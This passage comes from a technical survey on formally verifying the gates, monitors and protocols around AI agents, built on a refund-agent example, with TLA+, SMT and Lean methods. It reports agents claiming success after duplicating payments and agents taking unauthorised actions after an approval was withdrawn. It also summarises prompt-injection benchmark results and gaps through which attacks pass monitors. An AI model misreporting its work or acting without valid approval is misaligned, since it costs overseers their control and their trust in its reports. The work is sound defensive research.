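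The size of the improvement depends partly on how one reads the policies. The researchers required the customer to confirm each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, violations fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the retailer. The changes in task completion are small and could be due to chance. The agents coped far better than the blocked agents that Dantas and colleagues describe, perhaps because NOMOS reports which clause the agent broke, so it can try something else.

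Of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 broke one of two clauses that the translation into rules had missed. One of those clauses restricts which card or account can receive a refund. A solver can't find such an omission by analysing the rules, because nothing in them refers to the missing clause.

### A proof about the wrong rule

The clearest mistranslation came from a telephone company's policy, which requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue. The rule passed all of NOMOS's structural checks. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations in which the agent had completed its task, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

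A replay like this finds rules that are too strict, because they block work that people know was legitimate. It is much less likely to find rules that are too permissive, which are the ones that threaten constraint A. To find those, the shop would need records of refunds it should have refused. It could also use the solver to find the largest refund the rules allow and have an employee confirm the amount, since someone who would struggle to read a formula can easily see that $5,000 is wrong.

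Another option is to translate the policy twice, independently, and have a solver look for a request on which the two versions disagree. This misses any mistake that both versions share. For example, one airline clause forbids changes to basic-economy flights but allows passengers to change cabin. NOMOS's rule wrongly blocked cabin changes too, and so did the hand-written rule, so comparing the two could not have revealed the error.

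Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, add an SMT solver to the translation. Their system describes each tool call with a fixed set of facts, such as whether the user's task permits the tool and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. A language model proposes rules about these facts. Before anyone deploys the rules, the solver searches for a combination of facts $r$ and a decision $v$ that follow the rules $\mathcal{P}$ but violate a safety requirement $A$:

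$$\exists r, v:\ \text{Domain}(r) \wedge \mathcal{P}(r, v) \wedge \neg A(r, v)$$

If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules. Each fact can take only a few values, so the search covers every combination. While the agent runs, ActGov looks up what the rules decide without running the solver.

The proof applies to the facts as ActGov records them. Some come directly from the tool call, but a language model supplies others, such as where an argument came from. If that model mistakes an attacker's account number for one the customer provided, the gate can let the payment through without breaking any proved requirement. The method also assumes complete mediation, meaning that every tool call passes through the gate.

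Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four language models on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks for prompt injection. They developed the rules, with human review, on half of the attack cases and tested them on the other half. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. On AgentDojo, 3.1% to 6.9% of attacks succeeded without ActGov and none succeeded with it.

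The rules also stopped some legitimate work. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 77% to 60%. With rules developed for AgentDojo, it fell to 10%, though no attack succeeded in that test. These rules therefore seem to refuse too much rather than too little on unfamiliar tasks, which is safer for constraint A. A shop would still have to revise its rules whenever it gave the agent new kinds of work.

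### When allowed actions add up

A rule that checks each request separately, such as constraint A, can't limit the total across requests. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that overspends its budget by placing many orders, each below the approval threshold.

In August 2026, AWS added rules that take earlier actions into account, such as one that blocks a purchase once the total reaches a budget. Engineers write these rules in Dogwood, a new language based on Cedar. Cedar's analyser doesn't support such conditions, so AWS created a separate language for them (InfoQ, 2026). AWS can already translate policies from natural language into Dogwood, according to its *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Administrators can therefore generate more complicated rules than before, but they have less help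 finding mistakes in them.

An engineer can still prove that a simple limit on a total holds by describing it directly to a solver. Let $T$ be the amount already refunded and $a$ the next refund, and suppose the gateway allows $a$ only if $T + a \le 500$. The total starts at zero, and the solver has to check only that one arbitrary allowed refund can't take it above 500 dollars. By induction, the total then stays within the limit however many refunds the agent requests.

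This proof assumes that the gateway handles one refund at a time. But agents can send several calls at once, and InfoQ warns that a policy that works for sequential calls can fail when calls overlap. If two $300 refunds arrive together and the gateway reads the total before recording either, it allows both. The gateway also has to count a customer's refunds across sessions. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a Dogwood rule uses only the history of one session, so a customer who starts three sessions could still receive $400 in each.

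*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a real agent makes this kind of mistake. The agent could share calendar information, and each disclosure was acceptable alone, but the user had consented to only a limited amount in total. With no guard, an agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that tracked the total prevented all of these failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent based on another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

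### Rules that need two runs

Some rules are harder to enforce because a violation appears only when runs are compared. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, everything is the same except that the busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers 11. Either offer is acceptable on its own because both times are free, but the choice depended on the reason for the busy slot, so someone who knew the assistant's habits could learn something about that reason from the answer.

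The rule therefore concerns pairs of runs. Let $D(t)$ be the information that the assistant may use in run $t$, and $\alpha(t)$ the part of its answer that matters for privacy. For any two runs $t$ and $t'$ of the same task,

$$D(t) = D(t') \rightarrow \alpha(t) = \alpha(t')$$

Any single run satisfies this rule, because a run always gives the same answer as itself. A guard that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it can't detect violations, however intelligent it is. Detecting them requires comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

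A solver can compare runs if it has a model of the agent's possible actions. Pandey and colleagues' tool, AL-SYNTH, uses two copies of the model to search for a pair of runs that have the same task and permitted information but different answers, and in which every action passes its individual check. Any such pair breaks the rule. The tool tries short runs first, so it finds the simplest example, and its results matched an exhaustive search on small models. The search covers runs only up to a chosen length, and it shows what the permissions would let an agent do, rather than what a particular agent does.

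The researchers also showed such pairs to nine language models acting as guards. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked something in three. When they saw both runs together, eight detected the problem in all 30 trials and the other in 17. The proof implies that judging single runs can't work reliably, but the experiment shows that today's models can usually recognise the problem when they see both runs.

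It is less clear how often agents leak information this way. In 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling assistant, the researchers found no leak. A first analysis seemed to show one, but only the wording differed, not the times offered. Testing is harder because an agent may answer identical requests differently. An auditor then needs many runs to tell a real dependence from chance, and no finite number of runs gives certainty.

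The refund agent could break a similar rule. Suppose customers' files sometimes contain medical notes, and the shop wants refunds to depend only on the order. If two customers return the same product and only the one without a medical note gets a refund, both decisions may still satisfy constraints A and B. The simplest remedy is to keep the notes away from the model, so that its decisions can't depend on them. A verifier then has to show that no path leads from the notes to the model in any failure scenario, including when the agent reads from a backup copy of the customer's file.

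## What about crashes, retries and approvals that go stale?

The checks described so far treat a failed component as down for the whole run. But a gateway may crash halfway through a refund and restart two seconds later. The shop can then pay the refund twice, even though every message passed through every required intermediary.

### One approval, two payments

Suppose the main gateway keeps a list of refunds, including one for $400, and marks each one finished when the payment service confirms it. After a crash, it resends any unfinished refunds so that customers don't lose their money.

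| Step | What happens | Gateway's record | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway sends the refund, and the policy check and an employee approve it | Unfinished | $0 |
| 2 | The payment service pays and sends a confirmation | Unfinished | $400 |
| 3 | The gateway crashes before it records the confirmation | Unfinished | $400 |
| 4 | The gateway restarts and reads its list | Unfinished | $400 |
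| 5 | The gateway sends the refund again | Unfinished | $400 |
| 6 | The payment service pays again | Unfinished | $800 |

In step 5, the refund crosses every intermediary a second time. The policy check approves it again because $400 is within the limit, and the approval queue finds the employee's earlier decision and forwards the call. Constraint A holds because neither payment exceeds $500, and constraint B holds because the check approved both. The shop needs a third constraint, that the payments made under an approval $a$ never add up to more than the approved amount:

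$$C:\ \mathbf{G}\,(\text{total}(a) \le \text{approved}(a))$$

In one of the 32 failure scenarios listed earlier, only the main gateway is down, but it stays down. This trace can occur only if the gateway comes back.

### Searching every order of events

A model checker can find the trace without anyone specifying when the crash happens. The engineer first decides what to include in a state, which is everything the model records about the deployment at one moment. Here, a state includes whether the gateway is up, what its record contains, which messages are in transit and how much the shop has paid. A transition is one step from a state to the next. An invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the deployment can reach, such as $\text{total}(a) \le \text{approved}(a)$.

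Many engineers write such models in TLA+, a specification language developed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of communication protocols for agents, gives the general form of a TLA+ specification:

$$\text{Spec} = \text{Init} \wedge \Box[\text{Next}]_{\text{vars}}$$

$\text{Init}$ describes the starting state, $\text{Next}$ lists the allowed transitions, and $\Box$ means the same as $\mathbf{G}$. The brackets mean that each step either is one of those transitions or leaves every variable unchanged.

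Crashes and lost messages are additional transitions in the model. In the refund model, the gateway can crash whenever it is up, and a message can disappear whenever it is in transit. After step 1, the payment service may pay, the request may disappear or the gateway may crash. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, explores all three possibilities and everything that could follow them, skipping states it has already seen. If it searches outwards one step at a time, the first violation it finds is one of the shortest.

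For the gateway described above, that is the six-step trace. If the gateway also resends a refund when the confirmation is late, the search finds a four-step trace with no crash. The gateway sends the refund, the service pays, the gateway times out and resends it, and the service pays again.

*RECEIPT* (2026) applies this method to an AI agent that sends commands to a program which may exit between any two steps. Two model checkers examined every order of events in the model. The model broke five of seven required properties without the protocol's rules and none with them. In tests on real processes, the researchers reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events when a rule was missing, and the same tests passed when the rule was in place.

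### Making the approval single-use

The gateway can't solve the problem by changing when it updates its record. If it marks a refund finished before sending it, a crash between the two steps means the customer doesn't get the refund. If it sends the refund first, a crash before it updates the record leads to a second payment.

A recovering component could ask the payment service whether the money has gone out, but the answer may be "no" while the first request is still on its way. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that checking before a retry can't guarantee exactly one payment unless the maximum time a request can spend in transit is known. *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a computer-checked proof. Extra reads by the recovering side don't help, but a check by the receiving side when it accepts a request does.

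The repair is therefore to give each approval an identifier and have the payment service use it up. The service pays only if the identifier is new, and it stores the identifier in the same step as the payment:

$$\text{id}(a) \notin \text{used}$$

$$\text{used}' = \text{used} \cup \{\text{id}(a)\}$$

$$\text{total}(a)' = \text{total}(a) + \text{approved}(a)$$

The first line is a condition for paying, and the other two are the effects of paying. A prime marks a value after the step. In step 6, the service now finds the identifier in its list and returns the original confirmation instead of paying again. The two effects have to happen together, because a crash between them would bring back one of the gateway's two problems.

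The identifier must belong to the approval, not to the individual call. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has permission to transfer $500 once. The agent uses a single-use token, the confirmation is lost, and the agent requests another token. If the issuer has a record of only the old token, it issues a new one, and the agent transfers the money twice.

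Xu and colleagues found that agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 cases where the outcome of the first action was uncertain. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost. Their system, CapLease, ties requests for equivalent actions to one stored approval. It produced no duplicate actions in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted processes, provided that the receiving service recognised repeated identifiers, but duplicates reappeared when the service did not.

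Better models don't remove the need for this. Li found that frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when they could look up what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still in transit. Offering an identifier with every write cut the overall rate from 28% to 4%. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so the shop can't rely on them to notice the duplicates.

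### What the repair costs

The payment service now needs a list that survives crashes and that nobody restores from an old backup, because that would make used approvals valid again. Agent software can have a similar weakness. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six agent frameworks and confirmed that replaying a saved run can execute an action twice. Its remedy is also a gate outside the agent's software that recognises repeats.

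If the payment service runs as several copies, they must all share the list. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that this limits availability. Suppose two copies lose contact with each other, but each must still be able to pay using only its own information. If a refund request with an unused approval reaches both, both will pay, because neither can tell that the other has received it.

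The copies can avoid this by refusing to pay until they reconnect, or the shop can assign each approval to one copy in advance. Then a copy can keep paying its assigned refunds while disconnected, but customers whose refunds are assigned to a failed copy have to wait. To move their approvals to another copy safely, the shop needs proof that the first one hasn't already paid and can't do so later.

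### Amazon's experience with TLA+ and P

Most of the evidence that model checking finds such errors in real systems comes from cloud services, and Amazon has published the best-known account. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems. One was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had written informal proofs and tested the code extensively with lost, repeated and reordered messages. TLC, running on ten machines, still found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data, and the shortest trace showing this had 35 steps.

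Newcombe and colleagues say that AWS engineers had seen many combinations of events at least as complicated as this sequence, so it is not too unlikely to matter. In another case, several reviews missed a bug that surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and TLC found the bug in seconds. It then showed that the fix the team had already agreed on didn't work.

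These cases show that model checking can find serious errors in designs that experts have already tested thoroughly. But advocates of the method chose which cases to report, so we can't tell from them how often it does.

In a later account, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai write that many engineers found TLA+ difficult because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Teams at AWS now also use P, a language for describing a system as state machines that send each other messages. The team behind S3, Amazon's file storage service, used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write. Model checking helped the team remove several design errors early.

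Brooker and Desai also cite a 2014 finding that mishandled non-fatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems examined. The double refund is this kind of error, because the crash does little harm but the recovery pays the customer twice. Amazon tests recovery on running systems too, and ran 733 fault-injection experiments before Prime Day 2024.

Neither language shows that the code follows the design. Proving that it does is possible but takes much more work. *IronFleet* (2015), by Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research, proved the code of two distributed systems correct, one of which keeps copies of a service in agreement despite crashes. Developing the method and applying it to both systems took about 3.7 person-years, compared with a couple of weeks for the DynamoDB specification. A shop would probably model-check its refund protocol and leave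 proofs of code to the suppliers of its database and policy engine.

### Bounded models and larger deployments

TLC needs a finite number of states, so the engineer has to limit how many refunds, crashes and messages the model contains. *Anumati* (2026) models how one agent accepts another's policies and how that consent goes stale. Its model allows up to three policy versions, two versions of an agent's capabilities and four events per period of consent. All nine of its properties hold within these limits, but as the paper notes, this isn't a proof for larger numbers.

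Checking soon takes much more computation as the limits rise, because each extra refund can multiply the number of states. A model of seven cooperating agents in *TraceFix* (2026) already had 7.7 million states.

Small models are still useful because many errors involve only a few components. The double refund, for example, needs only one refund and one crash. But an error involving few components can take many steps to appear, as the DynamoDB error did, and there is no general rule for setting the limits high enough.

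A proof by induction, like the earlier one for a cap on total refunds, works without such limits. It has to show that no single transition leads from a state that satisfies constraint C to one that breaks it. The first attempt usually fails because the constraint alone is too weak. For example, a state in which the shop has paid $400 but the identifier is still unused satisfies constraint C, yet one more payment breaks it. The deployment can never reach that state, but constraint C doesn't rule it out. The engineer therefore adds a second statement, that the total is zero as long as the identifier is unused, and proves both together.

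Finding such statements is often the hardest part. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes tools that let AI agents find them for TLA+ specifications. The agent proposes a statement, a model checker looks for a counterexample, and the agent uses any it finds to revise the statement. A separate proof checker then verifies the final proof, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning.

### Why progress needs assumptions about time

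The proof of constraint C makes no assumption about speed. The brackets in the TLA+ formula allow any amount of waiting between transitions, so the proof covers a confirmation whether it takes a millisecond or a month. If no order of events can lead to a double payment, no delay can cause one.

Progress is different because the same brackets also allow a run in which nothing further happens. That run satisfies constraint C, but the customer never gets the refund. To prove that good refunds eventually go out, the engineer has to rule out such runs by assuming, for example, that a working connection eventually delivers its messages and that the payment service eventually stays up long enough to respond.

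Timeouts don't justify these assumptions. The gateway can't tell a crashed payment service from a slow one, so a timeout is only a guess that something has failed. It is a reasonable trigger for sending the same identifier again, but it isn't evidence that the first payment didn't happen.

Retries can also stop a system from making progress without breaking any safety constraint. If a service slows down, its callers time out and retry, which adds load and slows it further. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict this with a formal model. Brooker and Desai report that AWS now increasingly uses simulations to predict it, and they warn that the common advice to "retry N times on timeout" can leave a system stuck in this state.

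### When someone withdraws an approval

A single-use identifier doesn't help if the approval should no longer count. Suppose an employee approves the $400 refund, learns that the customer never returned the product, and withdraws the approval while the call is on its way to the payment service.

If gateways keep copies of approvals, a withdrawal takes time to reach them all. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) distinguish six stages, from the issuer recording a withdrawal to the actions it covers actually stopping. A gateway may have received and stored the withdrawal without yet enforcing it. In an audit of eight cases, treating one intermediate stage as the end gave a false report of completion in seven cases, and treating another as the end did so in five.

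*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking the approval in the same indivisible step as the action, which it calls commit-time authorization. The payment service would pay only if the approval is still live, covers exactly this refund and rests on facts that haven't changed. Any steps it depends on must also be complete, and the agent's task must not have been cancelled.

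A single approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose one employee approves a refund for version 7 of an order, and the order then changes to version 8. A second employee approves the refund for version 8 but then withdraws that approval. A service that checks each condition separately might accept the refund, because the first approval is still live and the second is for the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8.

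Santos-Grueiro collected 17 patched security flaws in three agent products to show that such mismatches occur in practice. In twelve, the product ran something the approval had never covered, such as a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as when someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. Thirteen of the flaws were in one product, OpenClaw, so they are little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

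The paper also tested whether agents notice a change by themselves. Their instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and one of these changed partway through each task. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised action.

| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
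| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

The better models follow a notice that approval has been withdrawn almost perfectly, but the withdrawal can come after the last message the model reads. The service therefore also has to check whether the approval still holds. No unauthorised action went through in the tests where it did, but this result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule.

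An indivisible check is simple when one service holds both the approvals and the money. If different services hold them, the approval service can issue a reservation, which is a single-use permission for one exact refund that expires after a set time. Withdrawing the approval then has no effect on a reservation already issued. If the reservation lasts $\tau$ seconds and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ seconds of the true time, the shop may still pay the refund as late as $\tau + 2\epsilon$ seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. Even safety therefore depends on the assumption that the clocks are this accurate.

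Shorter reservations reduce this risk but expire more often before the service can use them. Checking that nothing has changed can also block approved updates. When sixteen workers tried to update the same record at once, only one succeeded each time, because the first update made the other approvals out of date.

Santos-Grueiro proved the main safety properties in Lean. The proofs assume that every protected action goes through the check and that the list of used reservations never shrinks. They don't cover crash recovery, policy changes, or the Python code that ran in the experiments. The experiments didn't test an outage of the approval service or recovery across several machines.

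### When the outcome is unknown

After a lost confirmation, the shop has to decide whether it may send the refund again. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) compared four ways of deciding, using one artificial refund. They tested each method in 42 cases, which included crashes, lost confirmations, late payments and withdrawn permissions. The payment services differed in whether they recognised repeats or could report past payments. The results were the same in LangGraph and Temporal, two common systems for resuming interrupted work.

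| What happens after an interruption | Cases handled correctly | Refunds correctly completed | Cases with too many payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again under the old permission | 30 | 15 | 12 |
| Check the permission, then send again | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the same identifier | 31 | 16 | 9 |
| Look up the first payment and never resend | 42 | 21 | 0 |

Checking the permission again doesn't prevent duplicate payments, because an employee's approval may still be valid after the shop has paid. An identifier helps only if the payment service recognises it and still has it on its list. The last method did best, but it left six cases unresolved, with the money still reserved. The researchers chose the cases, so the results show which errors each method permits, but not how often they would occur.

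*KedgeFlow*, by He and Yu (2026), describes a gateway that also doesn't resend a request when no reply arrives. An approval creates an allowance for one exact action, and replacing the permission doesn't create a second allowance. The gateway uses up the allowance, checks that the policy hasn't changed, and only then sends the request to the target service. If no reply arrives, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and the allowance stays used.

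He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt per allowance succeeded. In another test, the target made a change but returned an error. When the agent tried again with a new request number, the gateway refused.

Using up the allowance before sending the refund protects the shop's money, but if the gateway crashes between the two steps, the customer gets no refund until someone investigates. He and Yu read the code and identified five points where a crash could leave a request half finished, but they didn't run those crashes. Their tests used one computer and a simulated target, and they list crash recovery and enforcement on every route to a real target as untested. If two allowances were issued by mistake for the same refund, the shop would still pay twice.

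Zhu and Wang model-checked crashes and restarts for agents that share a budget. In their main example, a coordinator has permission for two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a request, but the reply is lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and gives A's unspent payment to B. B pays again, A's original request then goes through, and the agents have made three payments.

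Their protocol places every unit of the budget in exactly one of six groups:

$$\text{available} + \text{in transit} + \text{reserved} + \text{quarantined} + \text{committed} + \text{forfeited} = \text{issued}$$

When a worker sends a payment request, the money is marked "quarantined". The full amount becomes available again only with proof that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later. If the payment happened but cost less than the maximum, the difference becomes available. A timeout never releases any of the money. *AID-Guard*, by Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), similarly permits a second attempt only after the provider certifies that the first had no effect and can no longer take effect.

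TLC explored all 16,592 states of a version of Zhu and Wang's protocol with two units of budget and two workers, and found no violation. When the researchers changed the rules so that a timeout released the money, TLC found an unsafe trace at a depth of only four. The researchers also killed real processes nine times across ten test runs, and a separate checker found no violation in the recorded events.

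The model is small, and the result assumes that agents can pay only through the gateway. Zhu and Wang also don't claim that every payment eventually resolves. If the payment service can never report what happened, the money stays quarantined or someone writes it off. In a shop, an employee then has to compare the unresolved refunds with the bank's records while the customers wait.

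## What has been verified for AI agents so far?

Most of the evidence that formal methods work at scale comes from computer networks, cloud permissions and databases. Since 2025, researchers have also applied these methods to the software around AI agents. Each project covers a different part of a deployment, such as the workflow that connects an agent's steps or the program that decides whether to allow a tool call. Most of the projects assume that these parts never fail.

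### A human step on every path

Developers often lay out an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a tool call or a human approval, and the connections show which step may come next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts these graphs from software built with four common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK), so the developer doesn't have to describe the workflow again for a model checker.

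Agentproof runs six checks on each graph. Five look for structural faults, such as a step that leads nowhere. The sixth concerns human approval and comes in two versions. The default version passes if the graph contains a human step anywhere:

$$\exists v:\ \text{human}(v)$$

The optional version takes a list $S$ of sensitive tools and requires a human step on every path from the start to any of them:

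$$\forall \pi \in \text{Paths}(\text{start}, S)\ \ \exists v \in \pi:\ \text{human}(v)$$

Suppose the shop's workflow sends complaints to an employee but sends refunds straight to the payment service. The default check passes because the graph contains an employee, even though no employee sees the refunds. In the optional check, Agentproof deletes the human steps and looks for a remaining path to a sensitive tool, as network verifiers do with waypoints. This check fails because the path to the payment service remains.

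Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 small workflows that they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. Five had structural defects: two contained dead ends, one could never reach its exit, one had a mislabelled branch, and one had a tool step that named no tool. Ten had no human step, though some of these did low-risk work that may not need one. Because the researchers chose the workflows, these numbers don't measure how common such faults are. The count of ten also comes from the weaker check, so some of the other eight workflows may still have a path that avoids the human step.

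Speed is not a problem for the structural checks, which took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. The 18 workflows had at most 12 nodes each.

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps. In one workflow, it found a missing review that ten random runs had not exposed. But such rules are easy to get wrong. One of the example rules, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, is meant to ensure that someone approves each software deployment. `F` means "at some later point", so a workflow that deploys the software first and asks for approval afterwards satisfies the rule. Constraint B requires the opposite order, so the shop couldn't use this pattern for its refunds.

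Another weakness is that Agentproof recognises human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in their names. It would overlook an approval step called `manager_review` and raise a false alarm. An automatic step called `human_readable_summary` would presumably count as an approval, which is more dangerous.

The graphs don't include component failures. This wouldn't matter if they contained every connection a failure could open, but Agentproof builds them from the agent's own software, and a shop would normally configure its gateways elsewhere. The refund agent's graph would probably show a call to the refund tool but no backup gateway.

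### Requirements that conflict after a failure

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) lists 30 requirements to check in systems where one agent divides a task among other agents and tools. Sixteen concern the coordinating agent, and 14 concern the stages that each sub-task goes through.

The requirements are in temporal logic. One of them resembles constraint B:

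$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{invoke}(e) \rightarrow \text{validated}(e))$$

Here $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every moment of every run". The coordinating agent may call an outside agent or tool $e$ only if $e$ has passed validation. Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validating component exists and works correctly, so they don't model its failure.

The failure of a sub-task is. A sub-task can fail, wait for a retry, move to a fallback or end permanently in an error state. This makes the catalogue more realistic than a plain workflow graph, but it also creates a conflict between three of the requirements:

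- The coordinating agent eventually starts every sub-task in its plan.
- It starts a sub-task only after everything that sub-task depends on is complete.
- A sub-task that reaches the error state stays there.

Suppose the refund agent has to look up an order before paying, and the lookup ends in the error state. The second and third requirements then prevent the payment from ever starting, but the first requires it to start eventually. All three can hold only if no sub-task that others depend on fails permanently. One remedy would be to change the first requirement so that it exempts sub-tasks whose dependencies have failed.

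A model checker could have found this conflict, but the paper's case study doesn't use one and only explains which requirements protect which parts of the design. Other researchers have searched for violations in the protocols that connect agents and tools. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses the model checker TLC to look for counterexamples up to 12 operations long, then tests which ones also occur in real software.

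### Rules checked at each tool call

A workflow graph doesn't show how large a refund is. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a monitor that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean. For a call $c$, together with the relevant facts and history, the monitor's decision is

$$\text{allow}(c) \leftrightarrow \bigvee_i \text{permit}_i(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_j \text{require}_j(c)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_l \neg\,\text{forbid}_l(c)\ \wedge\ \text{no\_error}(c)$$

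LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement that applies, and no rule forbids it. The last condition makes the monitor fail closed when information is missing. Suppose a rule forbids refunds on orders marked as fraudulent, and the record that would contain the mark is missing. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and refuses the refund, whereas a simpler monitor might treat the order as unmarked and allow it.

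Rules can also depend on earlier events, such as whether the customer has confirmed this exact refund. Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of such rules separately in temporal logic, then prove in Lean that the monitor's decision matches this meaning for every possible history. Lean checks the proof once, when an engineer builds the policy, so individual calls don't need their own proofs.

The guarantee assumes that every important call passes through the monitor and that the monitor receives accurate facts about orders and customers. It doesn't show that the rules match the shop's written policy. *Agenra* has similar limits, because its proofs cover a core written in Lean but assume that the Python program that passes calls to it works correctly.

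Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 runs without LeanGuard and none with it, as the design ensures. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the monitor's refusals included the broken rule, which could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when the refusals gave no reason. LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a refused call. In a replay of earlier refusals, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of their arguments, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method.

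LeanGuard refused much more legitimate work on DTap, a benchmark that tests agents with prompt injection. In a direct attack, the harmful instruction is in the request itself, and in an indirect one, it is in something the agent reads.

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

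Most of the loss in the last row comes from the agents' permissions, not from failing closed. The researchers let the agents read data but not change it, so many legitimate tasks were impossible. In the telecom tests, where legitimate tasks rarely change anything, completion stayed at about 75%. Agents failed 1,918 legitimate tasks with the monitor that they completed without it. In about half of these, the monitor had refused to register a medical patient. A check that failed closed because of an error was the first obstacle in only 103.

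The restriction to reading also makes the protection look better than it would be for an agent that issues refunds. All 289 attacks that still succeeded did so through what the agent said, such as telling a customer the wrong bill amount. A monitor that checks only tool calls can't prevent these attacks.

LeanGuard handles some failures. It records a call before running it, so a single-use refund can't go out again while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. It also refuses calls when the program that supplies its facts breaks, which caused 72 of its 1,702 refusals on τ²-bench. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* would let a call through if they broke in this way. But LeanGuard's proof covers only the monitor's decisions, not a backup route that opens while the monitor is down.

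### A proof about the program around the model

LeanGuard relies on another program to send it the agent's calls and carry out its decisions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved properties of such a program. In PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, they verified the loop that receives the model's chosen action and executes it. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification.

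In the Dafny code, the AI is a function with no body. The verifier lets this function return any action of the permitted types, so the result doesn't depend on how capable or well-behaved the model is. The proof compares a simple description of safe behaviour with a detailed description of the loop. It shows that both start in matching states and that each step of the detailed version matches a safe step of the simple one. By induction, every run is safe. Microsoft's IronFleet project used the same method for distributed systems.

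Moon and Varshney proved that the loop reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. These three rules wouldn't be enough for the shop. If the refund tool is on the list, the loop allows refunds of any size, so an engineer would have to add constraint A as a rule about the amount. A tool that can run any command would make the list almost useless, as Moon and Varshney warn.

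Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny rejects incorrect proofs, but it accepts a correct proof of a specification that is too weak. To guard against this, Moon and Varshney don't give the program's code to the model that writes the safety property, so it can't just restate what the code does. Their system also removes essential parts of each proof, or plants an error in it, and checks that Dafny then rejects it. Every path through two small workflows passed these tests, and Dafny verified each in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

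The second workflow searches documents before answering, but the template for safety properties had no field for this step. In a comparison run where the model could see the code, the model left the nearest field empty. The rule about that field was then true only because it had nothing to apply to, but the proof still passed every test.

The proof doesn't cover concurrency, hardware faults or bugs in the operating system. It also assumes the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop. A gate alone can't ensure this, so *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also requires the agent to be isolated. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified loop inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole program can reach.

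### Permissions that agents pass on

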